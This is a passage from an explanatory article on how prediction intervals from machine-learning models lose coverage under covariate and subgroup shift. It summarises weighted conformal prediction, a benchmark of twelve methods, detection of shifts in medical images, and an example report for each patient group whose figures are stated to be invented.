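If older people are rare in the calibration data but not absent, researchers can give the model's errors on them more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that this restores the coverage guarantee if only the distribution of inputs has shifted and the weights are the ratio of the inputs' density in the new population to their density in the old one.

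Suppose 10 of 100 calibration patients are over 60, and the model will serve the clinic where six in ten are. As before, each older patient has a weight of 6 and each younger one a weight of 0.44, so the weights total 100. The new patient also has a weight, but their error is unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. If the new patient is over 60, the total rises to 106, and their share is 6/106, or 5.7%. The method then adds up the weights in order of error, smallest first, until it reaches the required share of the total.

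The known errors hold 94.3% of the weight, which is enough for a 90% interval but not for a 95% interval. The 95% interval is therefore infinite, and the method is said to abstain. With 200 calibration patients in the same proportions, the new patient's share of the weight would be 2.9% and the 95% interval would be finite.

After a hard split, the calibration population has no patients over 60, so the density ratio for a patient over 60 is infinite. That patient then receives 100% of the weight, and the prediction interval is infinitely wide at any coverage level.

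Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Ordinary 90% intervals covered an average of 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% after a soft shift in two inputs. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the exact density ratio and 91.0% with estimated ratios.

Estimated ratios work well in that example but have no comparable guarantee. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that if the ratio is unknown, a method that guarantees coverage for every possible covariate shift must give nearly useless prediction sets. For instance, suppose the sets may miss at most 5% of outcomes, and the method may exceed that limit for at most 5% of datasets. Almost any given outcome, however absurd, must then be in the prediction set with a probability of at least 90%. Qiu and colleagues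 therefore propose a method whose guarantee is only approximate but improves as the sample grows.

### Twelve methods on seven engineering datasets

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of calculating 95% intervals on random, soft and hard splits of seven engineering datasets, repeating each test five times. The next table covers the hard splits. "Growth in error" compares the typical error on the hard split with that on a random split, for the median of the 11 methods that always give an interval. The last two columns are for the weighted conformal method.

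| Prediction | Training data | Hard-split test data | Growth in error | Abstained | Coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6-fold | 97% | 0.67 |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold | 100% | – |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4-fold | 95% | 0.93 |
| Water resistance of yachts | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70-fold | 100% | – |
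| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold | 100% | – |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | A second type added | 1.4-fold | 37% | 0.97 |
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | Before December | From December | 2-fold | 68% | 0.95 |

On random splits, all four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. On hard splits, the 11 methods that always answer had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75.

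| Method | Random | Soft | Hard | Width on hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Network with random units switched off | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Trees that predict a mean and a spread | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Random forest that predicts quantiles | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
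| Boosted trees that predict quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Network that predicts quantiles | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal, when it answered | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Width is the average interval length divided by the range of outcomes in the whole dataset. The methods that predict quantiles estimate the two ends of the interval directly.

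The soft-split averages look fairly good, but most methods lost another 0.05 to 0.10 in their worst subgroup. In three datasets the subgroups were bands of the split variable, so the worst subgroups contained the cases furthest from the training data.

The type of hard split mattered more than the method. In the first five datasets, the split variable was an input and the models had to extrapolate. Average coverage there was 0.46 across the 11 methods. For the jet engines and the sensor, the inputs largely overlapped but their relation to the outcome changed. Average coverage for these was 0.81.

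Coverage fell most where the models' errors grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. Some of this is arithmetic. An interval that contains 95% of normally distributed errors will, at the same width, contain 67% if the errors double and 41% if they grow 3.6-fold. The result is still useful because a few recorded outcomes from the new group can give an early warning. But small errors do not guarantee good coverage. The three methods with the smallest errors on hard splits had coverage of only 40% to 55% because their intervals barely widened.

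Choosing settings that improved the intervals on validation data from the training population did not reliably improve them on hard splits. Lawal and colleagues found that the gains tended to carry over to random and soft splits (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40) but not to hard splits (0.04), where the chosen settings beat the defaults in 49% of comparisons.

None of these datasets is medical, and three come from simulators. A yacht's water resistance rises steeply with speed, whereas a patient's right dose may change only gradually after age 60, so a medical model might lose less coverage. The reasons for the failures are more likely to apply to medical models than the percentages are, because the reasons depend on how the models calculate their intervals.

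### Three reasons the intervals failed

Tree models' predictions and intervals both stay constant beyond the training range. For buildings with 40% glazing, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, but the true average was 25.4. Coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04 for every tree-based method. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it widened the intervals by an amount suited to less glazed buildings.

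Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, but how much depends on the kernel. With the default kernel, the intervals for the ship's turbine contained every true value, but they were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel on training data reduced the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 for the turbine, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 for the buildings. It was impossible to tell from the training data which kernel would work outside it.

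Ensembles of networks also failed, but their results were more promising. Their intervals were usually wider where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, so they gave some warning about which predictions were worst. But the intervals were too narrow, with a coverage of 0.60. Widening them all by the same factor might fix this, but finding that factor would probably require outcomes from the new population. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether training data would be enough.

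### How often the weighted method abstains

The weighted method abstained on 85% of hard-split cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining is right when the calibration data contain nobody similar, but someone else must then make the decision.

The method did not always abstain when it should have. It estimates the density ratio with a classifier, which can give a finite weight to a case whose true ratio is infinite. For older concrete, it gave intervals for only 3% of cases, and a third of those intervals missed the true strength. The coverage of 0.67 is imprecise because it comes from about eight intervals per repetition.

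The method also abstained on many soft-split cases, where the theory allows an answer, because the calibration sets held too few relevant cases. It abstained on 76% of cases in the yacht dataset, where the effective sample size was 7, and on at most 1% in the four datasets where the effective sample size was above 120. Using exact density ratios did not help. The method abstained on 28% of cases with exact ratios and 26% with estimated ones.

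A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is harder to detect, because the inputs can still resemble the training data. The weighted method had good coverage on the jet engines and the sensor when it returned an answer, but that coverage was not guaranteed. If patients at a second hospital more often receive an opioid that is not recorded in the model's inputs, the density ratio cannot show this difference.

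### Ordinary patients in an unusual group

A group can differ from the training population even if none of its members looks unusual. Suppose a clinic's patients are half a standard deviation older on average than the training population, with the same spread. A rule that flags anyone older than 95% of the training population would flag only 13% of the clinic's patients. A test of their average age, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm, would detect the difference 47% of the time with 10 patients and almost always with 100.

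Age, sex and weight alone may not reveal that a single patient has a high BMI, but a hundred patients with a BMI over 30 will weigh more on average than the training population.

In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on 130,576 retinal photographs. They trained a classifier to distinguish images in the original mix from images of one subgroup, then compared its average output on two new samples, one from each source. The table gives the share of repetitions in which the best of their tests detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

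| Images per sample | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower image quality | 16% | 73% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients with other diseases | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Women only | 7% | 28% | 58% | 78% | 98% |

These sample sizes don't include the images used to train the classifier, which must also come from both populations. With 1% of the original training images, the test still detected lower image quality in 72% of repetitions with 100 images per sample.

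A test can detect a population shift that does not make the model less accurate. The model that graded eye disease in these photographs was correct on 86.8% of all test images, 84.5% of the lower-quality ones and 87.9% of those from women. An alarm about a clinic that treats only women would therefore flag a group on which the model was slightly more accurate than average.

For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing separately for a change in the data and for a drop in performance beyond a tolerable limit. The performance test requires outcomes, which may arrive late or never. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

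### Detecting harmful shifts without outcomes

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful shifts from inputs alone. Their method is for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which learn from millions of artificial datasets and can then make predictions for a new table without retraining.

The method takes a batch of 128 new cases and a set of "anchor" cases with known outcomes from the original population. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on the anchor cases. If the new cases resemble the anchor cases, these two aims conflict and the anchor error stays high. If the new cases are different enough, the network can do both, so an unusually low anchor error triggers a warning. The researchers set the threshold by repeating the procedure on 50 batches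 from the original population.

The test covered 14 datasets, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 percentage points. With TabICL, the method raised an alarm for at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful cases. The exception was a heart disease dataset, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points but the method raised an alarm for only 71% of batches. With TabPFN, it missed most of the shifted batches in two other harmful cases.

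False alarms were common in some of the harmless cases. On the dataset of hospital readmissions among patients with diabetes, the method raised an alarm for at least 92% of batches with either model, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. Most of the 15 simpler methods in the comparison also did badly on this dataset. For example, an alarm based on distance to the nearest neighbours detected 99% of the heart disease batches but also went off for every diabetes batch.

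Nguyen and colleagues explain that no method of this kind can be perfect, because accuracy falls only if the shift brings more cases that the model gets wrong, and inputs alone do not show which cases those are. They exclude changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. Their mathematical proof covers only very large shifts, and its conditions did not hold for any of the ten benchmarks they checked. The evidence for smaller shifts comes from the experiments.

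A batch of 128 is also larger than many doubly shifted groups, such as the 52 patients at the hospital with 500 records.

### What to report for each group

Coverage is hard to interpret without the width of the intervals and the number of people who received an interval. The table shows a possible report for 90% dose intervals at the hospital with 10,000 records. The group sizes come from the earlier example, and the results are invented.

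| | In-distribution | Age only | BMI only | Doubly shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 910 | 1,950 | 2,450 | 1,050 |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 60% | 20% | 96% |
| People answered | 901 | 780 | 1,960 | 42 |
| Coverage among people answered | 90% | 84% | 88% | 67% |
| 95% margin for coverage | ±2 points | ±3 points | ±1 point | ±14 points |
| Median interval width | 36 mg | 52 mg | 44 mg | 60 mg |

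Coverage is 87% across everyone who received an interval, which looks close to the 90% target. The doubly shifted group hardly affects this figure because so few of its members received an interval. The group's own coverage of 67% is uncertain for the same reason, but even the upper end of its margin of error is well below 90%.

Here the intervals are widest in the doubly shifted group, so their width would give a doctor some reason for caution, but they would have to be wider still to reach 90% coverage. Results for a method that abstains should also include its effective sample size, since a small one may explain why it abstained. If another method never abstains, its coverage includes the hardest patients, so a fair comparison would also score it on only the people for whom both methods gave an interval.
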